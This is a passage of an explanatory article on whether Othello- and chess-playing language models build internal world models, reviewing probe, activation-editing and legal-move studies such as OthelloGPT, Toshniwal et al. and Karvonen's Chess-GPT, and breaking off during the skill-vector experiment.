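# Chess-playing language models as evidence for world models

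## The question and the Othello experiments behind it

Chess-playing language models are neural networks that learn chess only from written records of games, without being given a board, the rules or the aim of the game. They train on next-token prediction: the network receives the beginning of a record and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a move, or part of one), and an algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The large language models behind chatbots go through the same procedure on ordinary text. Board games are convenient for studying this procedure because anyone can compute the true position after every move and compare it with what is inside the network, which is rarely possible with a novel or a news story.

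Researchers disagree about how such a network predicts well. It may rely on surface statistics, a long list of correlations between tokens, without representing the game itself. Or it may build a world model, an internal representation of a domain's state and how that state changes, and use it to make predictions. In chess or Othello, the core of that state is the board state, meaning which piece, if any, is on each of the 64 squares. The difference matters most in out-of-distribution games, which are unlike the training data. Correlations learned from familiar games may fail there, but a network with a working model of the board should still produce legal moves.

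### Reading and editing one square

Othello is a simple example of the problem. Two players, Black and White, place discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Every move must trap at least one enemy disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. Suppose E4 starts white. Black opens at E3, which traps the white disc between E3 and a black disc on E5, and E4 turns black. The game record now contains only the token "E3". "E4" never appears in any record, because the centre squares are full from the start and nobody can play there. Finding out what is on E4 therefore requires state tracking, which means working out the current board state from the list of moves alone.

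OthelloGPT is a small transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models. As it processes a game record, it computes lists of numbers called activations. Each layer reads from and adds to a shared vector, the residual stream, which in OthelloGPT has 512 numbers. To find out whether these numbers encode the content of square E4, researchers collect them from many positions, pair each set with the square's true content, and train a classifier on the pairs. The simplest such classifier, a linear probe, multiplies the 512 numbers by a table of learned weights to get one score each for "empty", "black" and "white", then picks the highest. A linear probe can do little computation of its own, so if it succeeds on new games, the activations already hold the square's content in an accessible form.

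Even if a probe can read a fact from the activations, the network may not use that fact to make its predictions. To test this, a researcher can intervene during a prediction, changing the activations so that the probe reads the disc on E4 as white instead of black, and see what the network then predicts. After Black opens with E3, White has three legal replies, D3, F3 and F5. If the disc on E4 were white, F3 would be illegal, while C4, E2 and E6 would become legal. If the predictions shift in that way, the network was using the information the probe reads.

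The question involves three claims, each stronger than the last. The first is that the board state can be read from the model's activations. The second is that the model uses the board state to choose its moves. The third is that the model is sound, meaning that it predicts a legal move after every legal sequence of moves that has a legal continuation. A high legal-move rate (the share of predicted moves that the rules allow) is consistent with soundness but cannot prove it, because a single illegal prediction in any possible game would refute it. Evidence for a weaker claim also does not establish a stronger one. The board state could be readable from a network's activations without the network using it to choose moves, or the network could use a board state that is correct in ordinary games but wrong in unusual ones.

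### OthelloGPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, chose Othello because its rules are simpler than those of chess, but it still has far too many possible games to memorise. They trained versions of OthelloGPT separately on synthetic and human games. The synthetic collection had 20 million training games, in which a program picked legal moves at random. The human collection had 140,526 games from two online sources, 7,605 from one and 132,921 from the other, and 80 per cent of these were used for training. Accounts that give a figure of about 133,000 human games match only the larger source. They gave the network no information about which squares are neighbours.

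After OthelloGPT was trained on the synthetic games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To check whether the model had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy only on games that did not begin with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of the game tree from the training data. The copy's error rate was 0.02 per cent.

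Linear probes for black, white and empty misclassified more than 20 per cent of squares at every layer. On an untrained network they misclassified 27 to 29 per cent, so training seemed to have added little. The untrained figure is well below the error rate from guessing because even random weights pass on some information about which moves are in the record. Non-linear probes, which are small neural networks, did far better, with an error of 1.7 per cent at the seventh layer, against 26.2 per cent on the untrained network.

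In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains why this first result didn't impress her. The probe is trained on true board states, but OthelloGPT isn't. If the activations were only a compressed copy of the move list, a powerful enough probe could decode the list and work out the colour of the disc on E4 itself. The probe's failure on the untrained network weakens this objection but doesn't remove it, since a trained network might store a cleaner copy of the moves.

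The board edits are stronger evidence of a world model. In 1,000 test positions, Li and colleagues picked one square and adjusted the activations step by step, from the fourth layer upwards, until the probe's output for that square changed. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it left out. The edits reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. Another 1,000 cases used altered boards that no legal game can reach, so remembered continuations could not help the network. Errors in those cases fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

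### "Mine" and "yours"

Changing the labels removed most of the doubt about the probes. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network to classify each square as "mine" (occupied by a disc of the player whose turn it is), "yours" or empty. Accuracy at the best layer was 99.6 per cent with these labels, compared with 75.0 per cent for linear probes with colour labels and 98.7 per cent for non-linear ones.

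The labelling suits a network that predicts both players' moves, because the same rule applies on every turn: a move is legal if it traps "yours" between "mine" and "mine". A network that worked with colours would need one set of rules for Black and a mirror image for White. The labelling also explains why the earlier linear probes failed. After Black's E3 it is White's turn, so the black disc on E4 counts as "yours". White replies at D3, which leaves E4 unchanged, but it is now Black's turn and the same disc counts as "mine". The activation pattern that represents a black disc on one turn therefore represents a white disc on the next, so a linear probe with one fixed direction for "black" cannot identify black discs on both players' turns. A non-linear probe can, because it can combine the square's label with whose turn it is.

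Nanda and colleagues also simplified the edits. At each layer, they added a multiple of the probe's direction *p* to the residual stream *x*, *x′ = x + αp*, without a step-by-step search. Changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without an edit, and erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with 2.73. Mitchell writes that this work made her rethink, and that she and her collaborators tried and failed to disprove it.

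Part of a probe's accuracy could still come from a simple record of who played where. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests this by comparing the Othello probes with summaries of the move list that never simulate a flip. The fullest summary shows the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. The world-model claim holds most strongly against this harder baseline when the probes use the "mine" and "yours" labels.

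Nanda and colleagues also found that from about move 30, the middle of the game, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the correct board, and increasingly so towards the end. This would not happen if the network always worked out the board first and then the moves. Edits to late positions still worked (0.112 errors against 1.988), so the network still uses the board. It probably also uses shortcuts, which get easier to find as the board fills up and most of the remaining squares become legal.

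### The bag of heuristics

The main objection to the Othello results concerns how the network computes its board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04, 2024) reported interim work by a group that included Adam Karvonen, who had built a similar model for chess earlier that year. The group's best guess was that OthelloGPT computes the board with many independent rules, each tied to a small part of it, rather than with one compact procedure. For instance, one neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, and it shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule does not apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It also misfires when B4 or C4 belongs to the player who just moved, and later layers have to correct it. The group also found 610 neurons involved in choosing moves, each of which detects, almost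 without error, the arrangements that make one particular move legal. They could not rule out that the network also contains a succinct algorithm.

Mitchell bases much of her verdict on this work. She thinks a world model should be like an orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system that shows the planets' positions. It should capture causes, be abstract, and take little effort to use. She accepts that OthelloGPT's board is causal, because of the edits. But she argues that if the heuristics conjecture is right, the system as a whole is closer to Ptolemy's epicycles, mostly accurate but tied to one version of the game and hard to adapt to a 10×10 board. She concludes that strong evidence for abstract world models in large language models is still missing. According to *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026), the deep-learning researcher Andrew Ng had drawn a much wider conclusion from the Othello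 work, that large language models in general build world models. The experiments cover one small network and one game, so Mitchell's caution seems right here.

The objection does little to weaken the claims that the board is readable and that the network uses it. The rules that the group found are largely rules for computing a board, and the results of the probes and edits hold however the network computes it. It is also not obvious what a tidier method would look like. A person would update the board move by move, but Nanda and colleagues note that a transformer would need as many layers as the game has moves, up to 60, to do the same. OthelloGPT has eight layers, so it has to do much of the work in parallel, and a parallel computation can look like a collection of local checks even if it follows a neat rule. The objection has more force against the claim that the model is sound, because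 rules that are each right most of the time can leave gaps in rare positions. A tiny but nonzero error rate is about what one would expect from such rules. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) allows for this by counting a representation that fits only approximately as evidence for a world model that explains part of the network's behaviour.

### Beyond a single network

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) asked whether the findings depend on one network and on the method of probing. They used the same two collections to train seven language models of different designs, including GPT-2, T5 and Mistral. With the full synthetic set, all seven predicted an illegal move less than 0.1 per cent of the time, though the rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent when the models had to produce two moves in a row. Yuan and Søgaard then linearly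 mapped one model's activations onto another's and found that the similarity between pairs of models ranged from 69 to 97 per cent. In the examples they plotted, the square represented most similarly to the predicted move was next to it on the board.

They consider this considerably stronger evidence than the earlier probes. It is broader, because it makes OthelloGPT hard to dismiss as a quirk of one architecture. But two networks that process the same moves may resemble each other because of the moves, not because both represent a board. The models compared had also trained on only 20,000 games, and at that stage 24 to 38 per cent of their predictions for random games were still illegal. The study did not edit the board represented in the models, so it adds little evidence on whether they use what they represent. It also doesn't answer the heuristics objection, because all seven networks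 could have learned local rules.

Two later studies bear more directly on Mitchell's demand for abstraction. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained transformers on pairs of Othello variants, including one in which trapped discs vanish instead of changing colour. A probe fitted to one game could edit the internal board of the other nearly as well as the probe fitted to that game. When the two games had the same rules but scrambled names for the squares, their internal boards matched almost exactly after a rotation. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, nearly rebuilt the 192 separate directions of the linear probes (64 squares times three contents) from a smaller set of codes for squares and codes for contents. About 60 per cent of the nearest neighbours among the square codes were real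 neighbours on the board. They do not claim that OthelloGPT itself represents the board in this form. Still, the board inside the network is more orderly than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests, though these studies used only eight-by-eight boards.

The best results all come from random games, which leaves a larger gap in the evidence. Li and colleagues' network trained on human games did clearly worse: 5.17 per cent of its top predictions were illegal, and the error of the non-linear probes never fell below 9.4 per cent. The small number of games may account for much of this. In Yuan and Søgaard's tests on new games of the same kind as the training games, a GPT-2 without earlier training on text made 17.7 per cent illegal predictions after 20,000 human games and 26.8 per cent after 20,000 random ones. By that measure human games are, if anything, easier to learn from. But they may also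 teach less about the rules, since good players avoid most legal moves and a network can predict their play well without learning what is legal in unusual positions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an Othello model trained on random games passed tests of coherence and that one trained on championship games failed them. So few human Othello games are on record that it is hard to separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its kind. Chess offers millions of human games, which made the next test possible.

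## Judging piece tracking from predicted moves: Toshniwal et al. (2022) and later tests

Before OthelloGPT, *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal et al., 2022) presented a way to test state tracking in chess without a probe. The test uses UCI notation, the format chess programs use, which gives a move's start and end squares. A bishop's move from f1 to b5 is written f1b5 in UCI, while PGN files, the usual format for chess games, give only the piece and its destination, Bb5. Toshniwal and colleagues split each UCI move into two tokens, one per square. If the game record stops after a start square, the model's next token predicts where the piece on that square will go.

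After the opening e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, White is to move and has a bishop on f1. If the next token is f1, the legal continuations are e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6, all on one diagonal. A prediction of g1 would suggest that the model has misidentified the piece on f1, because bishops only move diagonally. A prediction of g2 would suggest that it has lost track of the white pawn there.

The destination of a piece depends on good play as well as on the board, so Toshniwal and colleagues also wanted a prompt to test whether the model tracks where a piece is now. After the same opening, the prompt "N" (for knight) should produce f3 or b1, the squares of White's two knights. But UCI records do not name the piece that moves, so a model trained only on them would never have seen "N" used this way. The researchers therefore put the piece's letter before a random share of training moves, so that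 g1f3 sometimes appeared as N, g1, f3. A share of 15 per cent worked best with their largest training set. In the tests, only the prompt has a letter and the moves before it are plain UCI, so the model still has to work out from the squares which piece is where. A model trained with a letter on every move would have been poorly prepared for those plain records.

### Results from 15,000 to 200,000 games

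Toshniwal and colleagues trained 12-layer GPT-2 models from scratch on 15,000, 50,000 or 200,000 games. They tested them at 1,000 positions, each 51 to 100 moves into a game (counting each player's turn as one move) and reached by a sequence of moves that did not occur in the training data. They left out pawns, which have few possible moves. The table shows how often the model's top prediction was a correct location for the piece or a legal destination. The location results come from models trained with some piece letters, and the destination results from models trained on plain UCI.

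| Training games | Location, piece type about to move | Location, another type | Legal destination, piece the player moved | Legal destination, another piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 91.3% | 89.3% | 74.0% | 65.5% |
| 50,000 | 98.2% | 98.6% | 92.9% | 85.8% |
| 200,000 | 100% | 99.6% | 97.7% | 91.9% |

With enough training games, the model's predictions depend on where the pieces are, even 100 moves into a game. The method also avoids Mitchell's objection to probes, since it adds no classifier. But because it uses the model's outputs rather than its activations, it cannot show whether the network stores a board or gets the same answers in some other way, and researchers cannot use it to edit a board. The model with the perfect score for location also had help from its training data, in which letters named some of the pieces.

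The destination results reflect both knowledge of the board and habits of good play, because a model can often find a legal square for the piece a good player moved by imitation alone. The fall from 97.7 to 91.9 per cent for other pieces shows how much imitation helps. Some of those pieces had no sensible move. In one position Black's king was in check and the queen's only legal move was to c7, but the model predicted c6. The two sets of prompts also differ in their mix of pieces, with 318 kings in the 1,000 prompts for other pieces, compared with 130 for the pieces actually moved.

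Toshniwal and colleagues sorted the illegal predictions by cause. For the pieces that players actually moved, the model trained on 15,000 games chose a destination that was impossible for that type of piece 168 times in 1,000. With 200,000 games, this happened once. Moves through another piece fell more slowly, from 48 to 10, and moves that left the player's own king in check fell from 40 to 12. These two kinds of error, which involve several squares at once, were also more common for pieces that the player had not moved, with 26 blocked paths and 49 kings left in check. In 33 of the prompts for unmoved pieces, the king was already in check and a different piece had to respond. The model got 16 of these wrong.

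Another experiment restricted the transformer to the last 50 tokens, or 25 moves. Anyone who knows the current position can nearly always work out the legal moves without knowing how it arose, so a model that carried an up-to-date board forward would have little need for older moves. Under the restriction, the share of predicted destinations that were legal fell from 92.9 to 86.0 per cent with 50,000 training games, and from 74.0 to 69.5 per cent with 15,000. For 200,000 games, the published results for the restricted model are identical in every column to those for a different architecture, which looks like a copying error. An LSTM, an older design that keeps only a running summary of the sequence, scored 73.8 per cent with 50,000 games. The most likely explanation is that the transformer works out the position from the whole move list each time instead of updating a stored board, much as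 OthelloGPT seems to do.

### Separating the board from habit

A later experiment addresses the problem of habit more directly. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models only on games without any checks, so the models could not have memorised replies to check. They then looked for pairs of positions in which the same piece on the same square has the same two moves available. In one position the first move gets the king out of check and the second does not, and in the other position it is the reverse. A model that ranked moves purely by habit would prefer the same move in both positions, so it would never get both right.

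The smallest model, with 9.7 million parameters (adjustable weights), preferred the legal move in both positions in 65 per cent of pairs, and the largest, with 163 million, did so in 78 per cent. Models trained on all kinds of games scored 93 to 97 per cent. The 18,701 pairs came from only 1,162 games, and when Marosi and Antal used each game at most once, the check-free models scored 57 to 72 per cent. That is still far above zero, so the position affects the models' choices, but they may not represent all of it correctly.

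A model could be sensitive to the position and still break the rule about check. In a related experiment, Marosi and Antal left checks in the games but did not train the model to predict the replies to them. This model gave 48 per cent of its probability to moves that would have been legal if the king had not been in check, compared with 2 per cent for a fully trained model.

### Asking for the whole board

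A more direct test is to have a model write out the full position. Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, tried this with GPT-4o, a general chatbot model from 2024 that newer models have long since surpassed. They gave it the first 5 to 50 moves of real games. They scored each board it wrote by the chance that four consecutive random moves that were legal on that board would also be legal on the true one. The average score fell from about 0.6 for the shortest move lists to 0.015 for the longest. They point out that failure doesn't prove the model had not tracked the game, since the result also depends on how the request is worded and how well the model formats its answer.

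Complexity theory gives reason to expect trouble with long games. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved that tracking a chessboard from UCI moves is at least as hard as tracking five objects through any series of rearrangements. They translated each rearrangement into a fixed sequence of chess moves that shuffles five pieces in the same way. If the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, as is widely conjectured, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track the board for game records of every length. This is a worst-case result, and a transformer could still track every game of ordinary length. The proof also uses a specially arranged starting board and ignores draws, and Merrill and colleagues note that standard notation may make tracking easier.

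Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, compared a transformer with three recurrent designs, which update an internal state after each move and should in theory suit this task better. They trained the networks on 10 million human games from the website Lichess. After every move, each network had to output the full game state as 75 labels: the contents of the 64 squares, whose turn it was, castling rights, any en passant capture (a pawn capture available for one turn only) and two move counters. A state counted as correct only if all 75 labels were right. The table gives the results for the largest networks, with about 35 to 43 million parameters.

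| Network | Human games | Random games, same lengths | Random games, full length | Board alone, full-length random games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96% | 97.38% | 72.93% | 81.25% |
| SLiCE | 99.95% | 96.60% | 73.46% | 84.97% |
| Mamba-3 | 99.99% | 99.03% | 81.13% | 92.08% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96% | 98.71% | 61.19% | 87.44% |

Memorised games do not explain the scores on human games. About 17 per cent of the test positions followed move sequences that were also in the training data, but accuracy on the rest was still at least 99.93 per cent. Random games of the same length were harder, although every move in them had appeared in training. The networks got every state right in 99 per cent or more of the human games, but in only 74 to 89 per cent of these random games.

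Gated DeltaNet's score of 61 per cent, the lowest, was mainly due to the move counters, which it got right only 66 per cent of the time. It reproduced the board itself more often than the transformer did, although the transformer scored higher overall. Full-length random games last 328 moves on average, compared with 69 for the human games, so much of this test lies beyond the usual game lengths in training. Between moves 500 and 520, none of the four networks produced a fully correct state, even though 93 to 97 per cent of their individual labels were right.

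Walker and Lyons gave their networks the correct board after every training move, so their results measure whether a network can learn to track the board when it is taught to. They are no evidence that tracking emerges from predicting moves. Even with this training, the networks made more mistakes in random games than in human ones, so similar mistakes by a model trained only on moves would not show that it has no representation of the board. Model size also affects accuracy. With about 8 million parameters, the transformer got 74 per cent of states right in human games, while the recurrent networks got 97 to 99 per cent.

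### Applying the rules to a visible board

To predict a legal move from a game record, a model has to work out where the pieces are and then apply the rules to that board. Toshniwal and colleagues' destination prompts test both abilities together, so an illegal answer could come from a failure of either. A model that moves a bishop through a pawn may have lost track of the pawn, or it may not have learned that pawns block bishops. Walker and Lyons tested tracking without asking for a move. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, showed their model the board, so it could predict moves without tracking the pieces.

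Mészáros and colleagues trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on about 525 million positions, each paired with the move preferred by Stockfish, a leading chess program. The model received a text description of the current position, without the earlier moves, and nothing restricted its output to legal moves. In 2,000 test positions of familiar kinds, every move it chose was legal. The researchers had removed certain positions from the training data, such as those with three white queens. On test positions with more pieces of one type than a normal set contains, 97.2 per cent of the model's moves were legal. On extreme boards with up to 15 white knights and four white rooks, 90.2 per cent were legal, but only 2 per cent matched Stockfish's first choice. A later version of the study, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers* (2026),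 describes the model's rule-following as robust and its strategy as more limited.

The model also made legal moves in 96.5 per cent of starting positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because every normal pawn move is legal at the start of a Chess960 game, wherever the other pieces are. Mészáros and colleagues report that the model made such a pawn move in 851 of the 959 positions and a legal knight move in 74, which leaves 34 illegal moves. Nearly a third of the 108 answers that were not normal pawn moves were therefore illegal.

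Even when given the board position, the model sometimes made illegal moves that exposed its king. It made four illegal moves in 1,000 puzzles of unfamiliar kinds, and all four moved a pinned piece (one shielding its own king from attack). Such errors were rare, since 342 of the puzzles contained a pinned piece. Toshniwal and colleagues' model, which had to track the board itself, left its king in check much more often. Poor tracking may explain part of that difference, but their model had also learned from far less data (about 15 million moves).

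The choice of training positions can also greatly affect how often a model makes legal moves. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained three versions of a 25-million-parameter model on positions paired with best moves, then tested them on checkmate puzzles. The two versions trained on more than 13 million puzzle positions made legal moves 98.5 and 99.5 per cent of the time. The third, trained only on positions from games between chess programs, made legal moves 28.3 per cent of the time. Tang attributes the gap to the kind of positions, but the third version also trained on less than a two-hundredth as many positions. On either explanation, a high legal-move rate on positions like those in training is weak evidence that a model has learned the rules in a general form.

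## Reading and editing the board inside Chess-GPT: Karvonen (2024)

Toshniwal and colleagues used prompts to show that a chess model's predictions depend on where the pieces are, but this did not show whether the network stores a board. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, looked for a stored board with the probes and edits from the Othello work. He also wanted to know why OthelloGPT had done so poorly on human games, and suspected that it had too few of them to learn from. He therefore trained his models on 16 million human games from Lichess, about 120 times as many as in the human Othello collection.

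Chess-GPT comes in two sizes, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and one with 16 layers and 50 million. Both read PGN one character at a time, so "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" is 13 tokens, and both predict only the next character. Since PGN omits the square a piece leaves, the model has to infer from the rest of the record that "Nf3" has emptied g1.

The smaller model makes legal moves 99.6 per cent of the time and the larger one 99.8 per cent. They scored 46 and 64 per cent against Stockfish on its weakest setting, counting a draw as half a win. That setting plays at about 1300 Elo (a rating of playing strength). To check for memorised games, Karvonen searched the training data for a random sample of 100 games that the model had played. By the tenth turn, or 20 moves, none of them matched a training game. The model can't be reproducing whole games after that point, though it could still be using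 familiar patterns.

### Reading 64 squares

Karvonen trained a separate linear probe for every square *i* and every layer *l*:

*P*ᵢ,ₗ = softmax(*A*ₗ · *W*ᵢ,ₗ)

Here *A*ₗ is the list of 512 activations after layer *l*, and *W*ᵢ,ₗ is a 512×13 table of learned weights. The table has one column for an empty square and one for each of the 12 kinds of piece, six per player. Softmax turns the 13 resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

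Nanda and colleagues' "mine" and "yours" labels mattered in chess too. Karvonen used one set of 64 probes for White's turns and another for Black's. *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, the blog post that first described the project, reported that probes with fixed "white" and "black" labels for both players' turns got only 86 per cent of squares right.

On 10,000 games that neither the model nor the probes had trained on, the best probes classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly in the larger model and 99.1 per cent in the smaller one. Probes on untrained networks of the same sizes reached 74.7 and 75.0 per cent. These baselines are high partly because at least half of the squares on a chessboard are always empty. The difference is clearer in the F1 scores Karvonen reports for each class, which penalise both missed pieces and false alarms and have a maximum of 1. For the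 larger model, they range from 0.983 to 0.998 across the 13 classes. For the untrained network, the score is 0.82 for empty squares but about 0.47 for the opponent's knights.

Even at 99.6 per cent accuracy per square, many boards can contain errors, because a board is correct only if all 64 squares are. If errors were independent, about 77 per cent of boards (0.996⁶⁴) would be fully correct. For the smaller model, the share would be about 56 per cent (0.991⁶⁴).

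Errors are unlikely to be independent, however. A probe that puts a bishop on the wrong square usually makes two mistakes, one on the bishop's real square and one on the square where the probe puts it. Long, complicated games probably also produce more errors than openings. When errors cluster like this, more boards have none. An error rate of 0.4 per cent means an average of 0.256 wrong squares per board, so even in the worst case, where no board has more than one error, about 74 per cent of boards would be entirely right.

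That still allows an error in up to a quarter of boards, although only 0.2 per cent of the larger model's moves are illegal. Many errors may be on squares that don't affect the next move. The probes may also miss part of what the network stores.

The gap is much wider in a second chess model. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on 94 million Lichess games in UCI notation. The model predicts legal moves 99.9 per cent of the time, but their best linear probes get only 95 per cent of squares right, or about three wrong squares per board. They trained the probes on positions from the ends of games, which are probably harder to read than typical ones. Even so, a network that relied on a board with that many errors would probably make far more illegal moves, so the probe's output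 is at best a rough copy of the information the network uses.

Davis and colleagues also tested whether the activations depend on the position or on the moves that led to it. In chess, the same moves played in a different order often lead to the same position. From 200,000 move sequences, the researchers selected positions that at least ten different sequences had reached. At every layer, activations from sequences that reached the same position were more alike than activations from unrelated sequences, and the difference grew with depth.

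A network that computes the board should behave this way, but one that doesn't might too. Positions that recur so often are probably openings, where the different sequences share many moves. In the last layers, the activations may also be alike because the same position calls for the same next move. A harder test would have compared these positions with different ones reached by similar moves.

### Deleting a piece

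To test whether Chess-GPT uses its internal board, Karvonen deletes pieces from it. Suppose the model's most likely move is to push its pawn from c2 to c3. He takes the probe's column for "my pawn" on c2, a vector *p* of 512 numbers, and subtracts a multiple of it from the residual stream, *x′ = x − αp*. The game record that the model reads stays the same. He then samples five moves from the edited model's probabilities and counts how many would be legal if there were no pawn on c2. He always deletes the piece that the model was about to move, because if he deleted a random piece, most of the model's moves would stay legal whether or not the edit had worked.

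The table shows the results for 5,000 positions. The "edited board" is the real board without the deleted piece.

| Model | Moves legal on the real board | Moves legal on the edited board |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8% | 90.4% |

Without an edit, most of the larger model's moves are illegal on the edited board, typically because it moves the deleted piece. With the edit, 92.0 per cent are legal. Karvonen also tried a range of edit strengths (*α*) for each move and looked for one that produced legal moves, which raised the figure to about 98 per cent. That is an upper limit, because choosing the strength this way requires checking whether the resulting moves are legal.

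The edits are also crude. After the c2 pawn was deleted, the probes read the other pawns less clearly. According to *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen's second blog post, adding the vector for an empty square made the edits less successful. If the network stored the board as a table with one entry per square, replacing "pawn" with "empty" should have helped.

At least 6.6 per cent of the edited model's moves are legal only on the edited board, because 14.6 per cent are illegal on the real board and only 8.0 per cent are illegal on the edited one. The same subtraction gives at least 8.6 per cent for the smaller model. These moves are evidence that the network uses a board. If the vector only suppressed moves by the c2 pawn, the model would fall back on moves by other pieces, nearly all of which would be legal on the real board. Damage to the network could produce illegal moves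 too, but most of those should be illegal on both boards.

In Karvonen's example of such a move, a queen goes from d3 to c2, the square that the deleted pawn occupied. Merely suppressing the pawn's moves would not explain this. Most of the 6.6 per cent probably use the vacated square, but this is inferred from the published averages. Karvonen did not count these moves, and a few may have other causes. If the deleted piece is a king, for example, moves that would have exposed it to check become legal.

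An example from Davis and colleagues is harder to explain as suppression. After e2e4 d7d5, their model assigned 75.8 per cent of its probability to White's e4 pawn capturing the pawn on d5. They edited only Black's pawns, moving the d5 pawn back to d7 and the e7 pawn forward to e5. On this board the e4 pawn is blocked and has nothing to capture. The model's probability for moving it fell almost to zero, and 76 per cent went to White's d2 pawn. The edit did not change the e4 pawn, so the shift must have come from how the network relates the pawns to each other. However, this is only one position, from a very common opening.

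They also repeated Karvonen's deletions on a much larger scale, making nearly 500,000 edits. The share of the model's probability that went to legal continuations on the edited board rose from 41.0 per cent without the edit to 88.8 per cent with it. As a control, they added random vectors of the same length, which left the model's top prediction unchanged 98.75 per cent of the time, compared with 0.05 per cent for the probe's vectors.

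This rules out the possibility that any edit of that size would change the prediction, but a random vector is a weak control. A vector for a different pawn would have better tested whether the edit is specific to one square. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* used a similar control in a study of pinned pieces in another chess transformer. Its edits changed the model's output, but two controls, including a placebo direction for a broader concept, complicated the interpretation.

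The edits also failed more often in rare situations. Davis and colleagues had the least success when they deleted black queens on White's back rank, especially on a1. Black's pawns promote to queens on that rank, and most of the model's own illegal moves come just after a promotion. The researchers suggest that the model has seen too few promotions to handle them well.

Edits based on sparse autoencoders, a popular alternative to probes, had almost no effect. Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn, without labels, to rebuild activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Researchers hope each entry will match one meaningful feature, such as a knight on f3. Davis and colleagues report a success rate of 41 per cent for autoencoder edits, compared with 88 per cent for edits based on linear probes. The model scores 41.0 per cent with no edit. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders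 with Board Game Models* reports better results for reading, with an F1 score of 0.85 for rebuilding Chess-GPT's board, but linear probes still did better.

The deletion experiments show that editing activations along the probe's directions can change the model's moves, but how much the network relies on those directions in normal play is disputed. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports only a weak causal link between the board states that probes decode and the moves the model predicts.

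### Where edits work

Karvonen made most of his edits at several layers at once. He also tried editing the 8-layer model at one layer at a time, with these results:

| Edited layer | Moves legal on the edited board |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

A single edit at the fifth layer works almost as well as edits at several layers. An edit at the last layer achieves 42.5 per cent, barely more than the 41.0 per cent without an edit, because the move is probably already determined by then. Edits at the first two layers give worse results than no edit. A single-layer edit has to be strong, and a strong edit made before the network has represented the board may only damage other information the network needs.

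In the model that Davis and colleagues trained, the probes read the board most accurately at layers 7 and 8 of 12, while edits worked best between layers 3 and 7. The probes still got 94 per cent of squares right at the last layer, where edits were less effective. Their explanation is that an early edit comes before the network has encoded the relevant fact, and a late one comes after the network has used it. High probe accuracy at a layer therefore doesn't show that the network still uses the board there.

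The model's representation of the board also seems to form gradually. A probe on the input layer, before any processing, got 78 per cent of squares right, and accuracy rose to 90 per cent at layer 3 and 95 per cent at layer 6. The 8-layer model's board was most accurate at layer 6, but the 16-layer model did not match that accuracy until layer 12. A network that worked out the board in as few layers as possible and then chose a move should have needed about the same number of layers in both cases. In his first post, Karvonen suggests that the network computes many things in parallel instead.

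None of these experiments identifies the steps the model uses to turn a list of moves into a representation of the board. Without an account of those steps, the heuristics objection applies to chess as much as to Othello. *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* (Mei, 2025) proposes an algorithm for this in a GPT-2-style transformer trained on PGN records.

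### Imitating weak players

Human games, unlike random Othello games, contain information about the players' skill. Strong players and beginners often choose different moves in the same position, so a model can predict moves better if it estimates how good the players are. Karvonen trained a linear probe to tell players rated below 1550 Elo from those above 2050, using activations from turns 25 to 35. The probe was right 90.5 per cent of the time on the larger model and 69.3 per cent on an untrained one. He left out the players in between because most Lichess ratings fall in a narrow range, where differences in skill are hard to detect.

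The probe might be detecting something that only correlates with skill, so Karvonen again tested it by editing the model's activations. He took the average activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average activations over 2,000 games by weak players. He then added this "skill vector" to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model played against Stockfish at its weakest setting. Half of the tests began from the normal starting position and half after 20 random moves. Each percentage comes from 5,000 games.

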